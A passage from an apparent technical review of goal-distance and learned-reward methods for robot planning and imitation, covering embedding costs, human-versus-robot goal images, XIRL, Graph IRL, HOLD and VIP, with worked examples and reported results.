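Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, measured how much each part of the image contributed to the squared distance between DINOv3 embeddings. They used 360 simulated states from reaching, picking and placing tasks, with 300 candidate movements for each, and ran every candidate in the simulator so that prediction errors played no role. On average, 64% of the distance came from cells showing the background, 33% from those showing the robot and 2.8% from those showing the object. A contribution that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect their ranking, so they also measured how much each region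 contributed to the differences between candidates. The object contributed 0.31%.

The ratio of the robot's share to the object's is only a rough estimate of the weight $w$, because the shares are averages over partly matched pictures, whereas $w$ compares complete mismatches. The ratio is about 12, and with that value of $w$ the planner would leave 92% of the task undone. The object also had little chance to affect the ranking in some states. In 59 of the 60 placement states the robot wasn't touching it, and the candidates' true distances from object to goal typically differed by less than a centimetre.

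*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for LeWorldModel on Push-T. Moving the T-shaped block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for the same movement of the tool. For equal small displacements, these shifts give a $w$ of about 0.12, which would leave only a tenth of the task undone. Copying only the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the scenes.

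The size of the object may explain much of the contrast. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes with several small objects that the tool rarely hit. The model had solved 98% of Push-T trials but solved only 3 of 1,200 here, and the team could recover neither the tool's position nor the objects' from its embedding. They then also trained the network to infer the robot's action from two successive embeddings. After this change, the model brought its tool to a target zone in 99% of trials, but it pushed an object there in only 24%, 16% and 0% of trials at three levels of difficulty. A scripted controller that had all the positions succeeded in 100%, 100% and 28%.

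This is consistent with the embedding guiding the body better than the object. But the trials with and without an object were different tasks, and pushing an object is harder to plan than moving freely. The 24% is also only slightly better than always moving in one well-chosen direction, which solved 20% of the same trials.

Benchmarks can hide the problem if their definition of success includes the robot's posture. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists the criteria for five tasks. Push-T combines the errors of the tool and the block, and a cube-stacking task requires the gripper to be within 2 cm of its position in the goal image and the cube within 4 cm. A single-cube moving task counts only the cube. In four models examined on the stacking task, the gripper's position could be read from the embedding only to within 2.1 to 4.0 cm, which is too coarse even for the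 gripper's own 2 cm criterion.

They then trained models to make particular positions easier to read from the embedding. In one planner with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, doing this for the gripper's position raised stacking success by 7.1 points, while doing it for the cube's position lowered success by 7.7 points. A planner that placed the cube well but held its gripper differently would fail this test, although an owner whose goal photo shows a human hand may want exactly that result.

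### Planners that followed the arm

Planners that compare pixels showed this behaviour years before the current encoders. *Visual Foresight* (2018) reports a common failure in which the planner moves the arm to its position in the goal image and ignores smaller objects, because the arm and its shadow cover so many pixels. The goal image showed the robot's own body, so a full match was possible, but the arm was the easiest large part of the image to match.

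*Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used goal images that showed the object in its final place and no robot. The planners that compared pixels tended to pull the arm back into its base, because any visible arm contrasted with the empty background in the goal image. Pulling the arm back nearly matches that background but leaves the object where it was, so the robot fails the task.

They avoided this by giving the planner separate costs for the robot and the rest of the scene:

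$$C = \lambda \lVert \hat r - r_g \rVert + \lVert \hat o_w - o_{w,g} \rVert$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted state of the robot, such as its gripper's position, $\hat o_w$ is the predicted image without the robot's pixels, and $r_g$ and $o_{w,g}$ are the corresponding parts of the goal. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which has the same role as $w$. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero for pushing. For pick-and-place, they chose it so that the two terms counted about equally, and gave the planner three goals in sequence. When they used the robot term alone, the planner positioned the arm and ignored the block.

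To test the cost function by itself, they let the simulator predict the result of each movement and ran 100 pushing tasks. The planner moved the object to within 1 cm of its goal in 95% of trials when it ignored the robot's pixels and in 16% when it compared the whole image. They also trained a world model on one small arm and used it to control two larger ones. With the same world model, whether the planner succeeded at all depended on the cost function.

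| Task | Whole picture compared | Robot left out of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated Fetch arm | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Pick-and-place, simulated Fetch arm | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Pushing, real Franka arm | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

Hu and colleagues also tested goal images that contained a human arm. They filmed a person making five pushes, used the last frame of each as the goal, and outlined the arm by hand so that the cost could exclude it. The robot achieved all five goals with this cost and none with a cost that compared whole images. Five goals are very few, but this seems to be the most direct test of a human body in a planner's goal image. The paper doesn't describe what the robot did in the failed runs, so we can't tell whether it tried to copy the arm, retreated or did something else.

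To leave out the robot, the software needs the camera's position and a 3D model of the arm so that it can find the robot's pixels. In principle, the planner could then improve its score by hiding a misplaced object behind the gripper. Hu and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in practice, though a second camera raised pick-and-place success from 8 to 14 out of 20.

### Leaving out the body before or after encoding

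An embedding is harder to mask than an image, because the encoder mixes information between neighbouring cells. Liu and Ding's results show how much this matters in 21 simulated kitchen tasks, where a robot already holding an object had to bring it within 15 cm of its goal. The simulator again predicted the outcome of each movement, and the researchers could draw the same scene with or without the arm. The table shows how many tasks the robot solved with each measure of distance to the goal.

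| Goal distance | Arm removed from the images | Arm visible |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, all cells | 8 | 3 |
| DINOv3, only cells where the object should be | 8 | 2 |
| DINOv3, average of the object's cells | 9 | 5 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, all cells | 6 | 3 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, only cells where the object should be | 3 | 3 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, average of the object's cells | 8 | 3 |
| True distance between object and goal | 15 | 15 |

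Removing the arm before encoding usually helped. Restricting the comparison to the object's cells after encoding helped little, and sometimes made things worse when the arm was visible. This suggests removing a hand from a goal photo before encoding it, rather than ignoring the hand's cells in the embedding. The arm would also need to be removed from the robot's own images, or the planner could again lower the distance by moving its arm out of view.

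The one advantage of a visible arm was that DINOv3's distance over all cells ranked the candidates slightly better at the start of each task. Its rank correlation with the true distance was 0.200 with the arm in the picture and 0.045 without it. The arm was holding the object, so its position was a clue to where the object was. This clue is less reliable if the goal image shows a different arm, because the elbow and forearm are in different places.

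Hiding only the arm's appearance is a milder option. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot's pixels with a plain silhouette in training and in use. On three real tasks, policies trained on ordinary images succeeded in 92%, 70% and 98% of trials, and policies trained on silhouettes succeeded in 92%, 76% and 100%. The robot's colours and textures evidently weren't needed. But a silhouette still shows the arm's posture, and these policies had no goal image, so we can't tell from this test whether silhouettes would stop a planner from copying a person's arm.

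One can also specify the goal without describing the body and let a network fill in that part. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) describes a module that converts a target pose into a goal embedding for the planner. Planning towards these embeddings worked about as well as planning towards an encoded observation of the goal. In a cube task where the target didn't specify the arm's position, success fell by up to 10 points if the module didn't also receive the current embedding. This is probably because every goal embedding implies some position for the arm, and the module needs the arm's current position to choose a suitable one.

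### Demonstrations that the imitator cannot follow

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where the goal is a whole demonstration. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) trains an imitator to follow an expert's sequence of states as closely as it can when the two have different dynamics, meaning that the same action has different effects. The method compares only states, so the two agents must share the same state variables. Following the states as closely as possible is close to what a planner does with an unreachable goal. If the states include a posture that the imitator can't adopt, the same compromise between posture and task could result.

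Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, instead choose which demonstrations to learn from by scoring how likely it is that the imitator could carry out each one. To get the scores, they set up a separate decision problem and train a policy to solve it. Demonstrations with higher scores count for more in training, and those far from feasible count for little or nothing.

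For goal images, the equivalent would be to give less weight to goals with a large residual distance. That makes sense for a large collection of goals, but an owner with a single photo of the cup has no other goal to use. Scoring the whole picture would also reject too much, because the robot can move the cup to its new place even though it can't reproduce the person's fingers. Hu and colleagues' cost function discards the body and keeps the object.

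### Goal images that hardly show a body

A photo taken from a person's own viewpoint may show no more of their body than a hand. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can be learned about posture from such an image. The researchers used recordings of people wearing camera glasses and motion-capture suits, and trained a policy to generate two seconds of body movement. The error was the average distance between the joints' final positions and the true ones.

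Not moving gave an error of 42.6 cm. The policy reduced this to 40.5 cm without a goal and 39.2 cm with the goal image, a difference of only 1.3 cm. A network trained to predict the final posture from the goal image was off by 27.9 cm on average, while a policy that received the true final posture came within 10.5 cm. The difficulty was therefore mainly in working out the posture from the image.

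In such an image the body contributes almost nothing to the goal distance, so many postures score about equally. This would be good for the cup, since the position of the robot's elbow doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues wanted to reproduce the person's movement, so their error measure counts every wrong elbow position. Their results therefore don't show that an object would end up in the wrong place.

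Where posture matters, limiting the search to natural movements can supply some of the detail missing from the image. In a separate test, the team gave a planner first-person goal images and compared two ways of searching. The joints started an average of 70.4 cm from their goal positions. Searching directly over joint movements reduced this to 61.6 cm. Searching over target points for the head, pelvis and hands, with a trained policy filling in the rest of the body, reduced it to 37.4 cm.

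### Learning a better goal distance

The derivations use a fixed distance, but several methods from 2026 change it through training, which in effect gives less weight to whatever doesn't matter to the task.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) notes that an embedding can contain the state of the task even when the distance between embeddings hardly depends on it. Its method, SCALE, adds a training objective that makes these distances correlate with differences in the true state, which is needed only during training. The designer has to choose the state variables. *SWIM* (2026) points out that irrelevant variables can affect the distance if all variables count equally, and proposes learning their weights. For example, if the variables included the robot's joint angles, equal weights would make the distance more sensitive to the robot's posture as well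 as to the object.

Liu and Ding's DOCK gets its training signal from the arm. While a gripper holds an object firmly, the two move together, so the arm's joint angles reveal how far the object has moved. From about 10,000 simulated trajectories, they collected some 404,000 pairs of images with a known displacement $d_{ij}$. They averaged the embedding over the object's cells and trained a small network $f$ to turn this average $z$ into three coordinates, such that

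$$f(z_j) - f(z_i) \approx \frac{d_{ij}}{10\text{ cm}}$$

The goal distance is then the distance between the coordinates in the predicted and goal images. They also adjusted the last layers of the encoder and used images without the arm so that the network couldn't infer the object's position from the arm.

Using this distance, the planner solved 15 of the 21 kitchen tasks, as many as it solved using the true distance between object and goal. With the arm visible, it solved 12 with DINOv3 and 9 with V-JEPA 2, well above the results with frozen embeddings. But in new kitchens with new objects and a visible arm, it solved only 1 to 3 tasks in each of two sets of nine or ten. An arm that wasn't in the network's training data still worsened the result, so a human hand around the cup probably would too.

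Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, keep both the encoder and the world model fixed. They add a small network, the adapter, that changes the embeddings only when the planner compares them with the goal. At first it changes nothing. The planner starts close to the goal, where the original distance often works, and records its attempts. If $c_\theta$ is the adapted distance to the goal, and $e$ and $l$ are an earlier and a later image from a successful attempt, training reduces

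$$\max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l) - c_\theta(e)\}$$

so that later images end up closer to the goal by at least a margin $m$. Attempts then start from further and further away. Some failed attempts contribute too, if parts of them resemble successful ones.

In a simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway, the success rate rose from 54% to 98%, and in a U-shaped maze it rose from 82% to 96%. With the original distance, the planner had tended to head for places that looked close to the goal but were behind a wall. Each figure comes from 50 trials with goals the adapter had not been trained on.

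These tests involved a moving ball and no mismatch between bodies. The same training could in principle teach an adapter to disregard a hand, since the fingers in the goal image are missing from both early and late images of the robot's attempts. The training would need a person or program to judge when the cup was in place, and it would need successful attempts to learn from. A conflict between posture and task could prevent such attempts even when the robot starts close to the goal, because the original distance is smallest at a point short of the shelf.

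## Rewards learned from several bodies doing the same task

If a person's hand, a pair of kitchen tongs and a robot gripper each put a cup on a shelf, the three videos have little in common except the cup's progress from table to shelf. An encoder that learns to line up such videos in time should therefore pick up that progress and depend less on what is holding the cup. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) train an encoder this way and use its goal distance as a reward for a body, even one that appears in none of the videos. XIRL stands for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations instead of writing it by hand.

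Time-contrastive networks get their matching frames from synchronised cameras. That doesn't work across bodies, because a hand and a pair of tongs perform the task on different occasions and at different speeds. XIRL instead finds matching frames with temporal cycle-consistency, which Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019).

### Out to another video and back

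Each frame of the hand video has a nearest frame in the tongs video, by embedding distance. That tongs frame also has a nearest frame in the hand video. If this is the original frame, the original frame is cycle-consistent.

A network can't learn directly from this test, because the nearest frame changes in jumps. The trainable version replaces it with a soft nearest neighbour, a weighted average of all frames in which near ones count most. With $u_t$ for the embedding of frame $t$ in the hand video and $v_k$ for those of the tongs video, the outward trip leads to

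$$\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert u_t - v_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert u_t - v_j \rVert^2}}$$

The return trip gives each frame $k$ of the hand video a probability $\beta_k$, and the average of the frame numbers under these probabilities is $\mu$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_j \rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k \beta_k\, k$$

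The loss is $(\mu - t)^2$, so landing far from the starting frame costs more than landing next to it.

Suppose the embedding of each frame is a single number. The hand video has three frames, with the cup on the table (0), in the air (1) and on the shelf (2). The tongs video has only two, with the cup on the table (0) and on the shelf (2).

| Starting frame | Soft nearest neighbour | Return probabilities for frames 0, 1, 2 | $\mu$ | Loss |
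|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (table) | 0.04 | 0.71, 0.28, 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1 (air) | 1.00 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 (shelf) | 1.96 | 0.01, 0.28, 0.71 | 1.69 | 0.10 |

The middle frame has zero loss even though the tongs video never shows the cup in the air, because its soft neighbour falls halfway between the two tongs frames. The method can therefore tolerate a body that skips a stage. The match is still uncertain, since matching back to the original video puts only 58% of the weight on the right frame. Dwibedi and colleagues also penalise this spread of weight across frames, while the loss written out in *XIRL* contains only the squared error.

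The first and last frames have some loss because the embeddings lie close together. If training moves them apart to 0, 3 and 6 for the hand and 0 and 6 for the tongs, the loss falls almost to zero. If the encoder gave every frame the same number, $\mu$ would always be 1 and the average loss would be 0.67, so the method needs no separate margin to keep embeddings apart.

One weakness of the loss is that it never compares the order of frames in the two videos. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) makes this criticism and adds a term for the order of the whole sequence. In the example, if the tongs video's two embeddings swapped places, putting the empty shelf at 2 and the finished task at 0, every loss would stay the same. The only thing that favours matching table with table is that the pictures look alike and all go through one encoder.

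### What happens to the body

Zakka and colleagues don't label which body is in which video, so it isn't obvious why the encoder should ignore the body. The formulas provide part of the answer. As in the previous section, the embedding can be split into a task part and a body part. If the body part stays fixed throughout each video, at $a$ for the hand and $b$ for the tongs, it adds $\lVert a-b \rVert^2$ to every squared distance between the two videos. The factor $e^{-\lVert a-b \rVert^2}$ then appears in the numerator and denominator of both fractions and cancels, so the loss doesn't depend on how different $a$ and $b$ are.

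A body feature that changes during the task does affect the loss. If the fingers close in the hand video while the corresponding feature of the tongs stays constant, the return trip gives extra weight to the hand frames that most resemble the tongs, whichever frame the trip started from. Training can lower the loss by shrinking that feature.

Cycle-consistency therefore does not guarantee embodiment invariance. It removes some information about the body's movement from the learned representation, but doesn't require removing the body's colour. This partial invariance works quite well for measuring distance to a goal, because a fixed difference in colour doesn't change how a robot's reachable states rank by that distance.

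### A goal averaged over bodies

For the goal, Zakka and colleagues take the last frame of all $N$ demonstration videos and average their embeddings. With $\phi$ for the encoder and $x_i$ for the last frame of video $i$,

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i), \qquad r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert_2^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the average distance from a video's first frame to the goal, and it keeps the reward in a range that suits the learning algorithm. The reward compares every state with the same goal, so the robot doesn't have to keep pace with a demonstrator, as the robot in the pouring experiment with time-contrastive networks had to.

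When the goal is an average over videos of several bodies, a feature found in only one of $n$ equally common bodies shrinks to $1/n$ of its strength. Suppose a hand, tongs and a clamp supply equal numbers of videos, and a feature for skin has strength 3 for the hand and 0 for the others. Its strength in the averaged goal is 1. A steel gripper that finishes the task is then still at distance 1 from this goal, compared with distance 3 from a goal photo of the hand.

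No single body produces a picture with a skin feature of 1. That does no harm if the robot can't change the feature, but it can matter if the feature depends on what the robot does. Averaging the squared distances to all the final frames gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2 = \lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi(x_i) - g\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so the averaged goal ranks states by their average squared distance to the demonstrated endings. If half the demonstrators put the cup at the left end of the shelf and half at the right, and the embedding encodes its position, the reward is highest when the cup is in the middle, where nobody put it. The same could happen with arms that finish in different postures. Averaging is safest when the task has one outcome and the differences between the bodies stay fixed.

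### Three sticks and a gripper

To test the reward, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a 2D simulation seen from above in which an agent pushes three blocks into a target zone. The four agents are three sticks of different lengths and a round gripper with two arms. For each agent, they collected 1,000 successful demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone.

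The bodies need different strategies. The long stick can sweep all three blocks at once and takes 48 steps on average. The medium stick takes 60 and the short stick 82, while the gripper, which often moves one block at a time, takes 111.

In the main experiment, the team held out one body at a time, trained the encoder on videos of the other three, and used the resulting reward to train a policy for the held-out body. The policy received the positions of the agent and the blocks, and only the reward came from images, so the comparison between rewards is cleaner than in the pouring experiment.

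The rival rewards used the following encoders and classifiers:

- a single-view time-contrastive encoder, with the same averaged goal as XIRL
- a classifier that separates final frames from all others and uses its confidence as the reward
- LIFS, an earlier method that matches frames of different bodies by time and assumes that they work at the same rate

On the held-out bodies, agents learned the task better with XIRL's reward than with any of the other three. They also learned at least as fast as with the true reward in every case. The true reward changes only when a block crosses into the zone, whereas XIRL's reward also rises while the agent is on its way. The results come from five training runs per body, with 50 test episodes per evaluation.

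The differences between these bodies are fairly mild. When the medium stick is held out, the encoder has already learned from a shorter and a longer stick of the same shape. Holding out the gripper is a harder test, but the gripper also appears as a simple shape in the same clean scene.

### Human videos and a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues also trained an encoder only on real videos of people pushing an object, then used the encoder's reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. The arm learned the task in fewer attempts than with the simulator's sparse reward alone or with RLV, an earlier method that requires people to mark matching human and robot frames.

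The results in this test may not be due to the learned reward alone. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) reports that XIRL also used the environment's reward to improve its performance. The comparison with RLV is also loose, because RLV's figures came from its own paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

*XIRL* also includes 93 real videos that show nine ways of moving five pens into one cup and then another, including with bare hands, ski gloves, tweezers and clamps. A five-fingered hand took 11 seconds on average, and the clamps took 38. In examples that the encoder hadn't trained on, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of finishing. No robot learned from these rewards, and *XIRL* reports no policy learning on a real robot.

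Each encoder also covers only one task. Training an encoder took less than half an hour on a desktop computer, so most of the effort goes into collecting successful videos of several bodies for every new task. Later reward models such as *Robometer* (2026) are designed to score tasks and bodies that were not in their training data.

### Boxes instead of pictures

Kumar and colleagues found that XIRL's reward gets much worse when the robot's surroundings look different from those in the demonstrations. Their method, Graph IRL, keeps the cycle-consistency loss and the averaged goal but changes the encoder's input.

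An existing detection program draws a box around each object, and around the hand in human videos. The encoder receives the corners of these boxes and the distances between their centres, but not the image. One small network summarises each box, another computes how that box relates to every other box, and the results are averaged over all boxes to give the embedding of the frame. A hand and a gripper are both represented as boxes, so the encoder's input leaves out their colour and texture, as well as the background.

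In X-MAGICAL, the team trained the rewards in the original scene and the policies, again with an unfamiliar body, in scenes with randomised colours and shapes. With the long stick, Graph IRL succeeded in 99% of episodes and XIRL in 56%. With the gripper, the rates were 58% and 35%. When the team instead trained the rewards in the randomised scenes and the policies in the original one, Graph IRL came first for three of the four bodies.

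Graph IRL learned rewards for an xArm robot from 162 to 256 human videos per task. In simulation, it succeeded in 83% of pushing episodes, compared with 19% for XIRL and 51% for a hand-written reward. The policies were trained in simulation and then run on the real arm for 15 trials per task.

| Successes on the real arm, out of 15 | XIRL | Hand-written reward | Graph IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marked spot | 4 | 14 | 13 |
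| Push a cube to its goal | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Put a peg in a box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

There are too few trials to separate Graph IRL from the hand-written reward, but XIRL clearly did worse than both. XIRL's encoder was trained on pictures of human hands and then used to judge pictures of a robot arm, the situation Sermanet and colleagues had warned about.

Boxes leave out a lot that can matter. A box around a cup is nearly the same whether the cup is full or empty, and may not change when the cup is upside down. The corners are also positions in the image, so switching from camera A to the phone 20 cm to its right would still shift every box. The distances between boxes would stay the same if the objects were equally far from the camera.

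In *VIRL*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2025) criticize the loss of visual detail and restore some of it. Their encoder attaches visual features to each detected object and is trained to reconstruct the objects as well as align the videos. They report that their method had the highest success rate of those compared on a real robot.

### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) dropped this assumption in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They added random actions to X-MAGICAL demonstrations to make them worse, and chose equal numbers of videos for each count of blocks in the zone.

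The averaged goal clearly fails when the videos end with different numbers of blocks in place. If the embedding recorded only the number of blocks, and equal shares of the videos ended with 0, 1, 2 and 3, the goal would be 1.5. The squared distance to it would be 0.25 for one or two blocks and 2.25 for zero or three, so finishing the task would score no better than doing nothing.

But Mattson and colleagues gave XIRL a set of known goal states to average instead, and it still failed. With the medium stick held out, the policy didn't get any blocks close to the zone, so the problem must be mainly in the embedding.

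In the small example, suppose the tongs drop the cup straight away, so both tongs frames show it on the table. An accurate encoder would put both frames at 0. Every trip from the hand video would return to about the same place, and the average loss would be 1.17. If the encoder instead puts the last tongs frame at 2, the position of the hand frame that shows the cup on the shelf, the loss falls to 0.06. Training thus pushes the encoder to treat the end of a failed attempt like a success, using any difference between the frames. Mattson and colleagues plotted a failed attempt in which the reward from mixed videos rose sharply towards the end, which is consistent with this.

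They tried three ways of adding human judgement. One drops the embedding altogether and trains a network to output a reward $\hat r$ directly from each frame, using labels for which of two videos is better. Its probability that video $i$ beats video $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{s \in i} \hat r(s)$$

and training raises the probability of the recorded choices. A cheaper method sorts the videos into 18 groups by quality and applies cycle-consistency only within each group, so that failures line up with similar failures. The remaining method orders videos in threes and trains the encoder to put the better two closer together.

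| Reward | Labels | Rank agreement with true reward | Policy for the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | None | 0.78 | Reliably pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | No block near the zone |
| Pairwise preferences | 5,000 comparisons | 0.80 | Much better, but below XIRL on successes |
| Quality groups | About 600 ratings | 0.52 | Slightly below pairwise preferences |
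| Ordered threes | 4,000 batches of 32 | 0.44 | Poor, similar to a goal classifier |

Rank agreement, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether a reward puts whole attempts in the right order. It poorly predicted how well a reward would work in training. The reward learned from the quality groups had lower rank agreement with the true reward than mixed XIRL's reward did, but it produced a far better policy. A reward can order most recorded attempts correctly and still be wrong in the few states that training leads the agent to.

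The pairwise reward rose when blocks entered the zone but gave little guidance in between, and the agent learned to push in as many blocks as it could in one sweep instead of going back for the rest. The labels for all three methods came from the simulator's true reward. People would make mistakes when labeling, and might find 5,000 comparisons too many for a single task.

The results also cast some doubt on tests that use only successful videos. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that such tests can't separate progress from elapsed time, because both increase as a successful video plays. It recommends testing on failures, pauses, reversals and recoveries.

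### Successors that enforce the order of events

Several systems from 2026 still use temporal alignment but add constraints on order, and they mostly use it to train policies rather than rewards. *HOST* (2026) matches one human video to a robot's trajectory by combining cycle-consistency with a search for a path that only moves forward in time. *BATCH* (2026) allows a frame to have several neighbours in the other video, then aligns the two whole sequences.

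Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, replace cycle-consistency with a loss that prefers matches at similar relative times and penalises matches that run backwards. They found that noisy frames spread the weights of the soft nearest neighbour too widely, which caused return trips to end at the wrong frame. They adapted two existing encoders on about 64,000 pairs of human and robot videos, then trained policies and tested them on 23 unfamiliar simulated tasks. Average success for the two encoders was 18.7% and 18.0% with the new loss, compared with 13.6% and 12.7% with cycle-consistency.

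The same study measured how well the encoders match a human picture with a robot picture, which is close to what a goal photo of a hand requires. For each of 100 human frames, the researchers checked whether the nearest frame in the paired robot video showed the same stage of the task. The two adapted encoders matched 39 and 43 frames correctly, up from 15 and 14 before adaptation. On the team's own recordings of four other tasks, the adapted encoders got 56 and 61 right. Adaptation helps, but a goal photo of a human hand would still often be matched with a robot picture of the wrong stage.

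### Successors without alignment

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, use one network to redraw the learner's frames with the expert's body, instead of looking for a shared embedding. A second network, trained on expert videos, estimates how likely each redrawn frame is to follow the previous ones, and more likely frames earn a higher reward. This method outperformed its rivals in most of the simulated tasks, but one body was only a thicker version of the other. For real robots, the team scored recorded images and didn't train a policy.

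Other successors reward the movement of objects. *GenFlowRL* (2025) derives its reward from how points on an object move when a human hand manipulates it. In four real tasks, including pouring and folding, a robot arm carried out prepared movements that followed the human ones. The reward rose steadily, as a useful reward should when a task succeeds, but the arm wasn't learning from it.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) trains on the real robot. It uses human video to predict how tracked points should move next, and rewards the robot when the objects in front of it move as predicted. The paper criticises rewards that score an image by how much time is left in the demonstration. Starting from 10 demonstrations on the robot itself, the policies matched or outperformed earlier methods in simulation and on the real arm.

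## Rewards learned from large collections of human video

XIRL needs videos of several bodies for every new task. A reward trained on thousands of unrelated clips of people could serve many tasks, and the clips already exist. The best-known methods of this kind date from 2021 to 2023, so their results are out of date. But later methods adopted their main idea, which is to score an image by how long a person would take to reach the goal from the state it shows.

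### HOLD: counting the steps to the goal

Alakuijala and colleagues trained their method, HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), on the Something-Something dataset. Its 220,847 clips show members of the public acting out phrases such as "moving something up" with whatever objects they have. The clips last about four seconds and mostly come from hand-held devices. Without using the phrases, HOLD learns a function $d(s,g)$ that should grow with the number of time steps an expert would need to get from image $s$ to image $g$.

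HOLD-R learns this number by direct regression. It takes two frames of the same clip that are $\delta$ steps apart, and training reduces

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{\delta}\bigl(d(s^i_t,\, s^i_{t+\delta}) - \delta\bigr)^2$$

over all clips $i$, frames $t$ and gaps $\delta$. Any later frame can serve as the goal, so a clip of average length, 45 frames, supplies 990 pairs. The order of the two images matters. A cup can fall off a shelf in half a second, while putting it back takes much longer, and HOLD-R can give the two directions different values.

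HOLD-C uses the triplet loss of time-contrastive networks with a single camera and directly measures the distance between two embeddings. That distance is the same in both directions, so HOLD-C can't represent the difference between dropping a cup and putting it back.

Neither version has to predict correctly how long the robot will take. If a robot does everything at half a person's speed, the pictures still rank in the same order of closeness to the goal, and the method relies on that order.

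The reward for reaching image $s_{t+1}$ is

$$r = -\frac{\max\bigl(0,\; d(s_{t+1}, g) - d(g,g)\bigr)}{T}$$

where $T$ only sets the scale. One would expect $d(g,g)$, the distance from the goal image to itself, to be zero. But many clips run on after the person has finished. If the last five frames of a clip all look like the goal, HOLD-R has to give one number to pairs of identical images that are one to four steps apart, and the squared error is smallest at their average, which is 2. Subtracting $d(g,g)$ gives the goal a reward of exactly zero, and the maximum ensures that no other state scores higher.

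The subtraction works because the goal image comes from the robot's own camera and shows the robot's own arm. If the goal were a photo of a person's fingers round the cup, $d(g,g)$ would compare that photo with itself, while the robot's closest match would still show a gripper, so the subtraction would not remove the residual distance. HOLD transfers the distance function from humans to robots, but its goal images still show the robot.

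### How much faster the robot learned

Alakuijala and colleagues tested HOLD on five simulated tasks, adding its reward to a success signal of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. In a puck-pushing task, HOLD-C needed 80,000 steps to reach a level of performance that the success signal alone took 800,000 steps to reach. In a drawer-opening task, HOLD-C needed 150,000 steps to reach a level that the success signal alone had not reached after 2.75 million, a speed-up of at least 18 times.

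Part of HOLD's gain on the drawer task may come from a second goal image used there, which showed the gripper in the handle. With only the final image, the policy got stuck matching the arm's position.

The same weakness appeared in the puck task. Without the success signal, the policy quickly brought the gripper to its position in the goal image and ignored the puck. According to the paper, this happens because the parts of a scene an agent controls directly are good predictors of elapsed time. A hand moves in nearly every frame of a clip, whereas the object may move in only a few, so tracking the hand helps a network estimate time. This cause is separate from the arm's size in the image and would remain even if the arm were small.

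Some of the tasks were almost absent from the clips. No clip shows a person pushing a faucet from left to right, yet HOLD somewhat sped up learning on a faucet task. However, performance on human clips was a poor guide to performance on the robot. For both HOLD-R and HOLD-C, the network design that better ranked the frames of held-out human clips led to worse learning on the robot.

### VIP: a value that is also a distance

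VIP is probably the most widely used method of this generation. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained it on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of everyday activities. They start from the problem of learning the filmed person's policy, even though the video doesn't record the person's actions. This problem has an equivalent form (its dual) that doesn't involve actions and instead uses values, which measure how close each state is to the goal.

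VIP defines the value of a frame as its negative embedding distance to the goal, so training the value also trains the encoder. Let $d(o)$ be the distance between frame $o$ and the last frame of its clip, $o_0$ the first frame, $o'$ the frame after $o$, and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1. The loss is then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(o_0)\bigr] + \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp\bigl(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\bigr)\bigr]$$

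(The 2022 paper's final formula has the two distances in the exponent the other way round, but its derivation leads to this version, which the follow-up paper on LIV also uses.)

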